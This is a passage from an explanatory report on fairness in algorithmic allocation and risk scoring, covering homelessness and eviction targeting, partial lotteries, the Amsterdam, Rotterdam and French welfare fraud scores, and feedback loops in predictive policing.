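Here h is the average share of residents who don't need the help, g measures how unequal the neighborhoods are (from 0 to 1), and b is the share of the population the budget covers. If h is 0.6, g is 0.5 and b is 0.1, at least 67% of the people helped are in need, compared with 40% if the city chose neighborhoods at random. Perfect individual scores would raise this to 100%. But if the scoring system used more than a third of the budget, it would reach fewer people in need than the neighborhood approach.

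They also compared the methods in eight school districts around Los Angeles, using household income as a measure of welfare. They assumed that prediction would cost 20% of the budget and that school officials could avoid helping the best-off 30% of pupils. Choosing districts did better than scoring individual pupils around Los Angeles and in New York State, but not in Utah, where inequality between districts was about a quarter as large as in New York.

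In *Who Pays the RENT?*, Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for door-to-door visits to prevent evictions, even in St. Louis, which is highly segregated. They compared visiting every property in the neighborhoods with the most recent evictions with visiting only properties that a model rated as high-risk. One scenario for St. Louis County assumed that the budget covered all properties in up to three neighborhoods and that each visit reduced the risk of eviction by 30%. Visiting high-risk properties prevented an estimated 67 evictions, compared with 12 for visiting whole neighborhoods. These estimates come from risk scores, since nobody tested the visits.

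The results differ partly because the models make different assumptions. School officials can skip pupils who obviously don't need help, but canvassers who cover a whole neighborhood knock on every door. The St. Louis comparison includes the cost of travel but not the cost of building the risk score. Evictions are also rare and scattered, so most properties are at low risk even in the highest-risk neighborhoods. In the county, about 25% of high-risk properties had an eviction filing in the following three months, compared with 0.5% of the others.

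Choosing neighborhoods therefore makes most sense for a problem that is common and concentrated in a few places. It can also help people whose problems go unrecorded. A tenant whose landlord is forcing them out without going to court has no eviction filing to raise their building's score, but may still get a visit if canvassers cover the whole street.

### Putting the worst-off first

The strongest argument for strict ranking is that people in the greatest need should come first. If one person is likely to die on the street this winter and another can stay with a sister, it seems wrong to house the second because of a quota or a lottery. The philosopher Brad Hooker makes this objection to lotteries with the example of two patients who need the same medicine, one to stay alive and the other to save a finger. Moon and Guha accept that ignoring priority may be ethically or politically infeasible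 when some people's needs are much more acute.

On this view, fairness can require a gap between groups. If the first group in the example really has three times as many people in severe need, it should get three times as many places. Removing the gap would mean passing over people who need help more.

This argument is convincing when differences in need are large and the city can measure them. It is much less convincing when the city ranks people by small differences in a weak score. In Los Angeles, for example, prioritizing people with the highest VI-SPDAT scores was much like running a lottery, except that it favored people who disclosed more.

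The argument also fails if the records miss need in one group. Suppose the second group has 30 people in severe need, as the first does, but only 10 of them appear in the high-need tier. With 20 places, strict ranking serves 50% of the people in severe need in the first group and 17% in the second.

### Reserved shares

A city could reserve 10 of the 20 places for each group. If the second group actually has 30 people in severe need, 33% of those in each group get a place. But if the records are right and it has only 10, all of them get a place, compared with 33% of equally needy people in the first group. So whether the reserve is fair depends on how many people the records miss, which the city has to find out separately.

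Reserving a share of places for a group can make its total fairer without reaching the members whose need isn't on record. In this example, all 10 of the second group's places go to the people whose need was already recorded, and the 20 people the records missed still get nothing.

Cities can also reserve places for people in particular circumstances. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation*, prove that a single ranking can reproduce such reserves only if they are nested, meaning that each eligible group lies inside the next. For example, a ranking could reproduce reserves for veterans and for homeless veterans by putting homeless veterans first, then other veterans.

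A points ranking can't match reserves for both disabled people and homeless people, because some people belong to only one of these groups. Matching the disability reserve would require ranking a disabled person with a home above a homeless person without a disability, and matching the homelessness reserve would require the reverse. Changing the points can't solve this, so a city that wants to protect both groups needs separate reserves.

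Under a reserve, applicants have to prove that they are eligible for it, while under a ranking they have to prove that they belong above each cutoff, which may depend on several facts at once. For example, a housing authority might give priority to disabled people with no record of serious problems as tenants. A medical certificate proves only the disability, and a landlord's letter proves only the clean record, so the authority must consider them together.

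When applicants can't prove a claim, Huang and Lee's method removes the unsupported priority. This stops people from getting places they aren't entitled to, but it could exclude a disabled person who has no diagnosis. Likewise, a reserve for rough sleepers could miss many of them if it required documents they don't have.

### Lotteries near the cutoff

In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue for replacing part of the ranking with a lottery. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's idea of a claim, which is a reason of fairness for someone to receive something. Someone with a slightly weaker claim than another person still has a claim, so they should have a slightly smaller chance rather than none. Jain and colleagues accept Hooker's objection when claims are very unequal, so one of their proposals is to hold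 the lottery only near the cutoff.

A test on Swiss unemployment data compared strict ranking by predicted risk of long-term unemployment with a partial lottery. There were enough places for 25% of people. In the partial lottery, the 12.5% at highest predicted risk got a place automatically, and a weighted lottery among the next 25% filled the remaining places. Under strict ranking, about 63% of the people selected stayed unemployed for at least a year, compared with 44% of everyone in the data. The partial lottery lowered the share among those selected by only 0.8%.

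*Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* (Hardt and Casacuberta, 2026) helps explain why mixing up people close to the cutoff hardly changes the total benefit. These people benefit by similar amounts, so a planner can get close to the best allocation with rough estimates of how much each group would benefit. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the loss the planner will accept, rather than the 1/ε² needed to estimate every benefit precisely. If the planner accepts a 5% loss, these factors are 20 and 400.

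Jain and colleagues also tried a lottery for people whose scores were uncertain. They trained 11 models, each on a random half of the training data. Anyone whom all 11 models selected got a place, and the rest went by lottery to people whom at least one model selected, with better odds for those selected by more models. With one type of model, this distributed 32% of the places by lottery but reduced the success rate only from 64.3% to 64.1%. A lottery of the same size among people near the cutoff reduced it to 63.7%. Predictions can be especially unstable for people who resemble few others in the data, so this method could give some poorly recorded people a chance they would not otherwise have.

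A lottery can also keep the same people from being rejected every time. If a shelter, a rent assistance program and a job center use similar scores, all three may reject someone just below the cutoff. In one of the simulations by Jain and colleagues, the share of people whom every program rejected fell by more than 20% in exchange for a 2% lower success rate.

A lottery that gives everyone within a band of scores the same chance creates new cutoffs at the edges of the band. Several research funders already use lotteries of this kind. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) tested such designs on review scores from two AI conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation. Changing a single review by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

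Their alternative makes the chance rise steadily with the score:

chance = slope × score + constant, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1

The organizer chooses the slope, then sets the constant so that the chances add up to the number of places. Suppose four people with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 are competing for two places. With a slope of 2 and a constant of −0.6, their chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. A flatter slope gives more people a chance, but fewer places go to the people with the highest scores.

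A lottery among people who score near the cutoff still excludes anyone whose score is far too low because the records miss most of their problems. A lottery across the whole population would include them, as long as the city knows they exist. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) treats this second kind of lottery as a serious option when privacy rules or a tight budget leave too little information to target help effectively. It would usually be hard to justify for scarce housing, because many places would go to people with much less need.

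Lotteries can also help a city learn whether its services work, because chance rather than need decides which of two similar people gets a place. *Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (2026) tests ways to add randomness to the queues of a housing program in a large US county. The data cover 2,317 eligible people whom the program ranks by predicted risk of homelessness. The researchers simulated the outcomes and assumed that housing helps everyone equally, so the county would have to run such a lottery to find out who benefits most.

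## Benefit fraud scores and the people wrongly flagged

A fraud score ranks benefit claims by how likely an official is to find something wrong with them. To build one, an analyst needs past claims with known outcomes, but a welfare office usually knows the outcome only for claims it investigated. Each claim's label (the outcome on file) reflects an official's decision to check that claim and a judgment about whether the findings were serious.

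### How past checks distort a score

Suppose two groups file 1,000 claims each, and 100 claims in each group contain a serious mistake. Officials check claims from group A only when they have strong suspicions, but they often check claims from group B on weak ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a serious mistake | 100 | 100 |
| Claims investigated | 60 | 200 |
| Mistakes found | 40 | 60 |
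| Mistakes found as a share of investigated claims | 67% | 30% |
| Mistakes found as a share of all claims | 4% | 6% |

Groups A and B are equally likely to make mistakes. If the analyst trains a model only on investigated claims, group A looks more than twice as risky as group B. If the analyst trains it on all claims and counts the unchecked ones as correct, group B looks 1.5 times as risky as group A. Excessive suspicion of a group can therefore push its scores up or down, depending on how the analyst treats unchecked claims.

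The second decision can add its own bias. When a bank statement is missing, an official may assume that one applicant was careless and that another is hiding something. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) warns that fraud examiners tend to rely too much on an AI tool's risk score and to favor familiar patterns of fraud. If so, a score already in use can influence the labels for the next model, creating a feedback loop.

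A welfare office could avoid the selection problem by investigating a random sample of claims, but if 3% of claims are fraudulent, 1,000 random investigations will find about 30 cases of fraud and put about 970 honest people through an investigation.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may request bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

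In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find a problem in a larger share of them. Anyone who receives too much has to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as protecting people from that debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

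Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that lets staff see how much each feature contributed to a score. It used 15 features, including an applicant's earlier benefits, total assets and number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided features such as postal codes that could indicate ethnicity.

Any application with a score above 0.56 went on for further checks. According to the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch algorithm register, one enforcement employee was then supposed to check whether the application deserved an investigation, a second to investigate it, and someone in another department to decide whether to pay the benefit.

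The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation worthy", which is an official's judgment and not proof of fraud. Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom behind the main outside audit, explains the problems with this data in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that its labeling was open to subjective interpretation. More than 50% of the training data carried the "investigation worthy" label, although staff had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population.

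This mismatch affects what a cutoff of 0.56 means. If live applications differ from the training data only in how common problems are, an analyst can convert a score like this:

live odds = score odds × (odds in live applications ÷ odds in training data)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a score of 0.56, the cutoff, means odds of about 1.27. If half of the training cases but only 7% of live applications deserve investigation, the odds for a live applicant at the cutoff are about 0.1, which is about a 9% chance of deserving investigation, not 56%. To keep the 56% standard, the city would have needed a cutoff of about 0.94. These figures are rough because 7% is the share of applications staff flagged, which may differ from the share that deserved investigation.

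### Choosing which errors to equalize

openresearch.amsterdam's *Fairness Handbook* sets out the city's approach to choosing a fairness measure, which begins with the groups a system might harm and the kinds of harm it might do. For Smart Check, the main worry was the harm of an investigation without cause. The city therefore decided to equalize the false positive share, so that wrongly flagged people would make up the same percentage of every group.

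The city also considered the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people whom the system flagged wrongly, but rejected it because it saw this as a test of the model's efficiency rather than of the burden on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also more practical to audit than the false positive rate, because an auditor can calculate it by re-examining only the flagged applications. For the false positive rate, the auditor also needs to know how many of the unflagged applications were in order.

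Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model, before the city tried to remove its bias:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model is unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures. An applicant who has done nothing wrong is 1.7 times as likely to be flagged if they are not Dutch. The model is unfair to Dutch applicants by the last measure, because a flag against one of them is more likely to be wrong.

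An example with 1,000 applicants from each group shows how both can be true. The model flags 346 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and 530 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. It wrongly flags more non-Dutch applicants, but investigators also uphold many more of the flags in that group. Because the two groups' recorded base rates differ, a theorem rules out satisfying all of the common fairness measures at once.

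The base rates come from officials' judgments. If investigators judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, some of the 353 "correct" flags against them were mistakes, and the actual false discovery rate for this group was higher than 33%. So the last row is weak evidence that the model was biased against Dutch applicants.

Lighthouse Reports does not name the dataset behind these four rows. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants were investigation worthy. These shares are far above the 7% that staff had flagged, and they suggest that the figures come from the training and test data. But the figures could also come from the city's first trial on newer applications, because the gap in false positive shares matches the 30% gap that the city found there. They don't describe the 2023 pilot, which used a different version of the model.

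### The first trial and the reweighting

In that first trial, the pre-pilot, the city ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The Pulitzer Center also reports that the model was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

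The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which few governments do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often.

The example of groups A and B suggests one way a model trained on the caseworkers' own investigations could end up with the opposite bias. If caseworkers often investigated Dutch applicants on weak grounds, a smaller share of those investigations would have found anything. Features common among Dutch applicants would then have lowered the model's risk scores. This fits the pattern, but other explanations are possible.

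Amsterdam tried to correct the bias by reweighting the training data, which changes how much each past case counts. The city gave more weight to investigation-worthy applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality, and did the reverse for applicants who were not investigation-worthy. Los Angeles researchers had changed some of the recorded outcomes when they revised the VI-SPDAT, but Amsterdam changed only the weights.

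A common version of this method uses the formula:

weight = (group's share of records × label's share of records) ÷ share of records with both

Here is an invented training set of 1,000 applicants:

| | Records | Weight | Records after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation worthy | 270 | 1.13 | 306 |
| Western, not investigation worthy | 330 | 0.89 | 294 |
| Non-Western, investigation worthy | 240 | 0.85 | 204 |
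| Non-Western, not investigation worthy | 160 | 1.23 | 196 |

Before weighting, 45% of the Western applicants and 60% of the non-Western applicants are labeled investigation worthy; afterwards, the figure is 51% in both groups. Features that merely correlate with nationality are now much less useful to the model. Weighting makes the groups look equally risky in this set of records, on the assumption that they should, but it doesn't identify which labels were wrong.

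In Amsterdam, reweighting brought the false positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants almost level. The bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, remained. Reweighting also widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting increased that difference too.

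Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that balancing nationalities would not guarantee fairness to other groups, for example women with a migration background. The city's council of benefit recipients also opposed the project. But in internal tests, the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead.

### What happened in the live pilot

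In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot to June through August, while the city's register lists it as April through July.

The bias reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be. The model also failed at its main task, finding applications that deserved investigation. It mostly led to more investigations, and was about as likely as the caseworkers to find an application that deserved one.

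Some of the project team wanted another 12 months to test and improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with enormous bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

### Possible causes of the reversal

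Lighthouse Reports points out that a cutoff that was too low would explain why investigations increased, and the city could have fixed that by raising the cutoff. But a low cutoff doesn't explain why the extra errors fell on women and Dutch applicants.

The reweighting may have overcorrected, because the city chose its weights to balance a set of past investigations, and live applicants were a very different population. This could explain the reversal by nationality. It is a less convincing explanation for the reversal by gender, because the city didn't reweight by gender. Still, reweighting by nationality had already widened the gap for parents, so it may have had side effects for women too.

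Chance may also explain part of the gap, since the pilot was small. Suppose the model screened 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 men and about 98 women, or 22% more women than men. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in six. If it had wrongly flagged twice as many people in each group, that probability would be about 3%. The gender gap is therefore concerning, but it may not be a stable property of the model.

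The pilot's pattern also resembles the caseworkers' earlier errors. In both cases, officials decided whether a flag was justified, so their habits might have produced the same pattern. A change in who was applying might also have produced it. The pre-pilot is evidence against officials' habits being the only cause, because experts reviewed those flags too, but the errors fell mostly on men and non-Dutch applicants.

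Running the old and new procedures side by side would have made it easier to choose between these explanations. Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two.

### What the outside audit could check

European data protection law prevented the city from giving journalists the applicants' individual records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists instead sent code to city officials, who ran it on the real data and returned only totals. These came as confusion matrices for eight demographic characteristics in the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, from the model before and after reweighting.

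This is far more access than most agencies allow, and it let the journalists find the problem for parents, which the city had not looked for. But they had to trust that the city ran the tests correctly. They saw no sign of manipulation, and the results largely agreed with internal reports. However, the city could not recreate its original split of the data into training and test cases, and some results for the reweighted model differed from the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain.

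The audit examined one characteristic at a time, so it couldn't settle de Zwart's point about women with a migration background. Like the city's own tests, it also relied on officials' judgments to determine which flags were wrong.

An agency without group labels can't do even this much. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for such cases, which searches for bias without data on protected groups.

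### Rotterdam, the childcare scandal and Michigan

Rotterdam used a score to rank people already receiving welfare. Its inputs included their clothing and fluency in Dutch, and it singled out single mothers with migrant backgrounds. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Journalists revealed the bias in 2023, after trying for more than a year to obtain the material.

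van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that Rotterdam could have identified the biases before using the score, by examining its categories in light of the history of Dutch welfare. This is persuasive for a feature like language, whose connection with migration is obvious. It would have been less help in Amsterdam, where the designers had removed the most suspicious features and the model was still biased.

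The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did much more damage. The national government used an algorithm to create risk profiles, and over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amnesty International found that the system flagged non-Dutch nationals more often and adapted itself over time without meaningful human oversight. Some families lost their homes because they could no longer pay the rent or mortgage. The practice became public in 2019, and the government resigned over it in 2021.

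The US state of Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Being accused of fraud is a much heavier burden than waiting for a review. An audit should therefore record what happened to people after the system flagged them, such as a demand for repayment or a stopped benefit, and how long any error took to correct.

### France's family benefits score

CNAF, the French family benefits fund, serves 13.8 million households. Its local offices use a score to find households that are likely to have been overpaid. CNAF's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) describes the new version, in use since January 2026, which is designed to predict overpayments of more than €600 over six months. The model uses income and the amount of benefits received, but not nationality, gender, address or the results of earlier checks.

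The score prompted about 160,000 checks in 2024. That was 6.5% of the checks in which staff examined documents or met the claimant, and less than 1% of all checks, most of which are automatic.

The burden falls heavily on single parents. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), the minutes of a meeting with its ethics committee, gives figures for the previous model. Single parents made up 49% of the households with the highest 1% of scores, and staff checked nearly all of them. Single parents' share was this high partly because 31% of single-parent households had a long-running overpayment, compared with 18% of all households.

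That difference explains only part of the burden. Single parents made up only 27% of the households with long, large overpayments, so even a perfect system that picked such households at random would select far fewer single parents. The rest of the gap may arise because their overpayments are easier to predict from the records. The gap also depends on how many households CNAF checks. According to estimates in the minutes, single parents would make up about 50% of checks if CNAF checked the top 1% of households, and 40% to 43% if it checked the top 5%. Although their share would be lower at 5%, the number of single parents checked would rise from about 69,000 to at least 276,000.

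The score is designed to find only overpayments, although the mistakes that cause them can also cause underpayments. CNAF (2025) defends this by saying that claimants or its offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments but only 40% of overpayments. This is a reasonable argument for the agency's budget, but a family may still wait months for money it is owed, and the 90% can include only underpayments that CNAF knows about.

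Fifteen organizations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. Ten more had joined by January 2026, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, the digital rights group leading the case. The French ombudsperson supported the claim of discrimination in an opinion to the court. On January 15, 2026, CNAF published the source code of its current model for the first time.

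The plaintiffs also obtained an internal CNAF study of both models. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, a court filing, cites the study's finding that people on several means-tested benefits, single mothers and families receiving an allowance for a disabled child are overrepresented in the top 5% of scores. CNAF replied that the study was not reliable evidence of discrimination, and that a system for finding overpayments naturally targets low-income households more than wealthier ones. The plaintiffs take this as an admission. The central legal question is whether a higher rate of overpayment justifies the extra checks on these groups, or whether the agency should choose a method that burdens them less.

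### New tests in the United Kingdom

The UK government is testing an AI model that picks claims for review in Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Staff will make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

A month earlier, a member of parliament had asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals had proved justified, and how the results varied by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions answered that it doesn't use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and it gave no figures by group.

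The answer is consistent with the test, because a review checks whether a claim is correct rather than investigating fraud. But people the model wrongly selects will still have to go through a review. The figures the member asked for would be just as useful for judging the new model.

### Scores, caseworkers and random checks

The best argument for a fraud score is that the alternative may be just as biased and harder to examine. When Amsterdam abandoned Smart Check, it went back to relying on caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, according to the city's own analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back to caseworkers was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has postponed it several times.

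There is also a case for checking claims in general. Nicolas Grivel, who heads CNAF, argued to its ethics committee that family benefits depend on what people declare about themselves, so mistakes and fraud are inevitable. He added that fraud weakens the system for those who need it (CNAF, 2025).

These arguments support checking claims and measuring human bias, but they don't show that a particular score is worth using. Smart Check was not clearly fairer than the caseworkers or clearly better at finding problems, and a model can apply the same error to every application in a city. Fraud is also rare, which makes false alarms common. Amsterdam's council of benefit recipients put it at around 3% of applications. Suppose a score catches 80% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 applications, it flags 24 fraudulent ones and 97 honest ones, so about four out of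 five flags are wrong. Smart Check also looked for serious mistakes, which are more common than fraud, but the same problem applies.

Some critics reject such scores altogether. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that risk profiling has systemic problems and offers legal and scientific arguments for challenging governments' use of it. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organization that reviews public algorithms, would allow the profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strictly defined conditions and without characteristics such as gender.

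Random checks would spread the burden evenly and produce better labels. CNAF's minutes describe them as the only alternative to using claimants' economic circumstances. How many checks would be wasted depends on how common the problem is. In France, random checks would find a long-running overpayment in almost one household in five, while in Amsterdam they would very rarely find fraud. A city could use a score for most checks and a small random sample to test whether the score is missing people or singling out the wrong ones.

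Preventing mistakes would spare people an investigation. Since March 2025, France has automatically filled in much of the income information for two major benefits, which has made many checks unnecessary. De Zwart suggested using Amsterdam's technology to find people who are entitled to welfare but have never applied. Mistakenly sending a letter to someone who doesn't qualify would do little harm, but the city may have no record or address for the people who most need the letter.

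## Predictive policing and the records it creates

If a police force sends patrols to the places with the most recorded crime, its officers will find more crime there, partly because they are there to see it. They record what they find, and those records help determine where the next patrols go. Fraud scores are similarly based on past investigations, but patrols can repeat the cycle every day.

### Forecasting places and listing people

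Predictive policing uses data to pick likely targets for police attention. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* divides it into two main kinds. Place-based tools forecast where and when crime is likely, while person-based tools forecast who will be involved in it.

The best-known place-based tool is PredPol, which its maker renamed Geolitica in 2021. It divides a city into small boxes and treats crimes a little like earthquakes, which often set off aftershocks nearby. For each box:

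expected crimes today = background rate + sum over past crimes of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly this effect fades. Suppose a box averages 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1. The day after a burglary, the forecast is 0.047, more than twice the usual rate. After 30 days, it falls to 0.021. Police then patrol the boxes with the highest forecasts. The older practice of hot-spot policing also sends patrols where crime has been concentrated, but it uses simpler maps of past incidents.

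Person-based tools produce scores or lists of names. Essex Police's model, for example, uses data on people's associates and treats mental health problems and drug use as markers of criminality, according to Computer Weekly's *UK police forces ‘supercharging racism’ with predictive policing*. An area flagged on a map may no longer be flagged the next day, but a person on a list can attract police attention wherever they go, and each new stop can add to their file.

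### How patrols attract more patrols

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the feedback loop in place-based policing as an urn of colored balls. Each ball is a recorded incident, red for area A and black for area B. Every day, a police officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area of that color. If the officer sees a crime there, another ball of that color goes into the urn, but crimes in the unpatrolled area add none.

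Whenever a new record enters the urn, the chance that it comes from area A is:

(A's records × A's crime rate) ÷ (A's records × A's crime rate + B's records × B's crime rate)

The existing records therefore influence both where the officer goes and what enters the new data. If a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B, the model eventually sends every patrol to B. If patrols were assigned in proportion to crime, B would get only 52% of them.

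The table shows a simplified version that uses average results. In each round, the police divide 1,000 patrols according to the incidents found in the previous round.

| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Incidents found in A | Incidents found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 4 | 429 | 571 | 43 | 63 |
| 11 | 278 | 722 | 28 | 79 |
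| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 51 | 8 | 992 | 1 | 109 |

The second round is exactly right, because the first-round patrols were equal. After that, B's lead grows by 10% every round, although nothing about crime has changed. By round 25, B appears in the records to have about 11 times as much crime as A. A force that kept all its old records would reach the same result more slowly.

When two areas have the same crime rate, new records don't correct an imbalance left by past patrols. If those patrols left 600 records in one area and 400 in the other, the split in the urn model will probably stay close to 60:40 forever, so the police will never learn that the crime rates are equal.

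Reports from residents weaken the loop because people can call about a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. If the model gives equal weight to reports and to incidents that officers discover, the formula in Ensign and colleagues' paper gives B 53.6% of the patrols in the long run, close to the correct 52.4%. This result assumes that residents of both areas report crime in proportion to how much there is.

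### Discounting what police were there to see

The correction is to discard more of the discovered incidents from the area that gets more patrols. If 90% of patrols go to one area, the police should leave out 90% of the incidents they discover there when they update the forecast, and 10% of those they discover in the other area. With two areas:

chance of keeping a discovered incident = share of patrols that went to the other area

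In round 25 of the example, this means keeping 91% of the 9 incidents from A and 9% of the 100 from B, or about 8.4 and 9.2. B's share is then 52.4%, as it should be. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. A force could instead keep every incident and divide by the number of patrols, which gives 10% for A and 11% for B.

The correction requires no changes to the forecasting software because it only filters the data going in. Ensign and colleagues tested it on a version of PredPol that learned from the previous 180 days of incidents. In simulations spanning 300 years, the ordinary forecasts varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct split. The corrected forecasts were still noisy, but they varied around the correct split.

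To use this method, a police force has to know where its officers were and which incidents they discovered themselves. It should discount only those incidents, since residents' reports don't depend on patrols in the same way. It also needs to keep some patrols in every area, because no weighting can recover information when patrols find no incidents. By round 51, area A gets only 8 patrols, which have a 43% chance of finding nothing.

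*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025), which simulates how fairness changes over time, reached a similar conclusion. It ran a policing model with 105 combinations of settings, and the model's average unfairness score rose from 0.7% to 21.5%. The rate at which police discovered incidents outside the predicted hot spots explained 69% of the variation in the results, and a higher rate made the system fairer. But police found fewer incidents in total under the fairest settings, so a police chief who judges patrols by how much crime they find has a reason to avoid those settings.

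The urn model leaves out the possibility that patrols may prevent crime. If they do, records from a heavily patrolled area could fall instead of rising. Ensign and colleagues also acknowledge that their correction may fail if reports and discoveries don't track the true crime rate.

### Oakland's drug records

Ensign and colleagues' main simulation used data from Oakland, California. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac had run PredPol's published algorithm on the city's drug crime records and compared the results with estimates of drug use from public health surveys. The algorithm would have repeatedly sent police back to the same neighborhoods, concentrating patrols in areas with many residents from racial and ethnic minorities.

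The records were a poor guide to drug use from the start. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, while a randomly chosen area had 7. The two areas had an estimated 3.69 and 2.36 drug crimes a day, so the first had 87 times as many records but only 1.6 times as much estimated drug crime. If patrols were divided between the two areas in proportion to estimated drug crime, the first would get 61% of them. In the urn simulation that used only discovered incidents, it eventually got all of them.

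Makers of the software objected that their products don't work this way. PredPol said it doesn't use data on arrests or drug offenses. Azavea, which made the rival product HunchLab, said its models focus on property and violent crime and use reports from victims. The objection is a good one, because police find drug crime mainly by looking for it, while burglary victims usually call them. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that come to police attention, and officers on the scene report about 6%.

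So the Oakland study is strong evidence against forecasting drug crime from police records, but weaker evidence about burglary forecasts. Leaving out arrests doesn't make the data neutral, though. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, much of the bias in police records may come from differences in how willing communities are to call the police.

### High-crime districts that few victims report

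A crime reaches the records only if someone reports it and the police accept the report:

chance of a record = chance that someone reports the crime × chance that police record it

A crime can be missing from police records because nobody reported it or because police rejected the report. The 2024 paper on underreporting gives the example of Kensington, where police tended to reject reports from White working-class residents, while people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes.

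*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) shows the effect of the first step most clearly, using a simulation of Bogotá, Colombia. The city's chamber of commerce regularly surveys about 10,000 residents on whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts.

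Usaquén had the lowest reporting rate and, tied with none, the highest crime rate:

| | Usaquén | Kennedy |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who were victims of crime | 18% | 13% |
| Victims who reported it | 13% | 28% |
| Reporting victims per 100 residents | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Predicted hot spots as a share of true hot spots | 20% | 126% |

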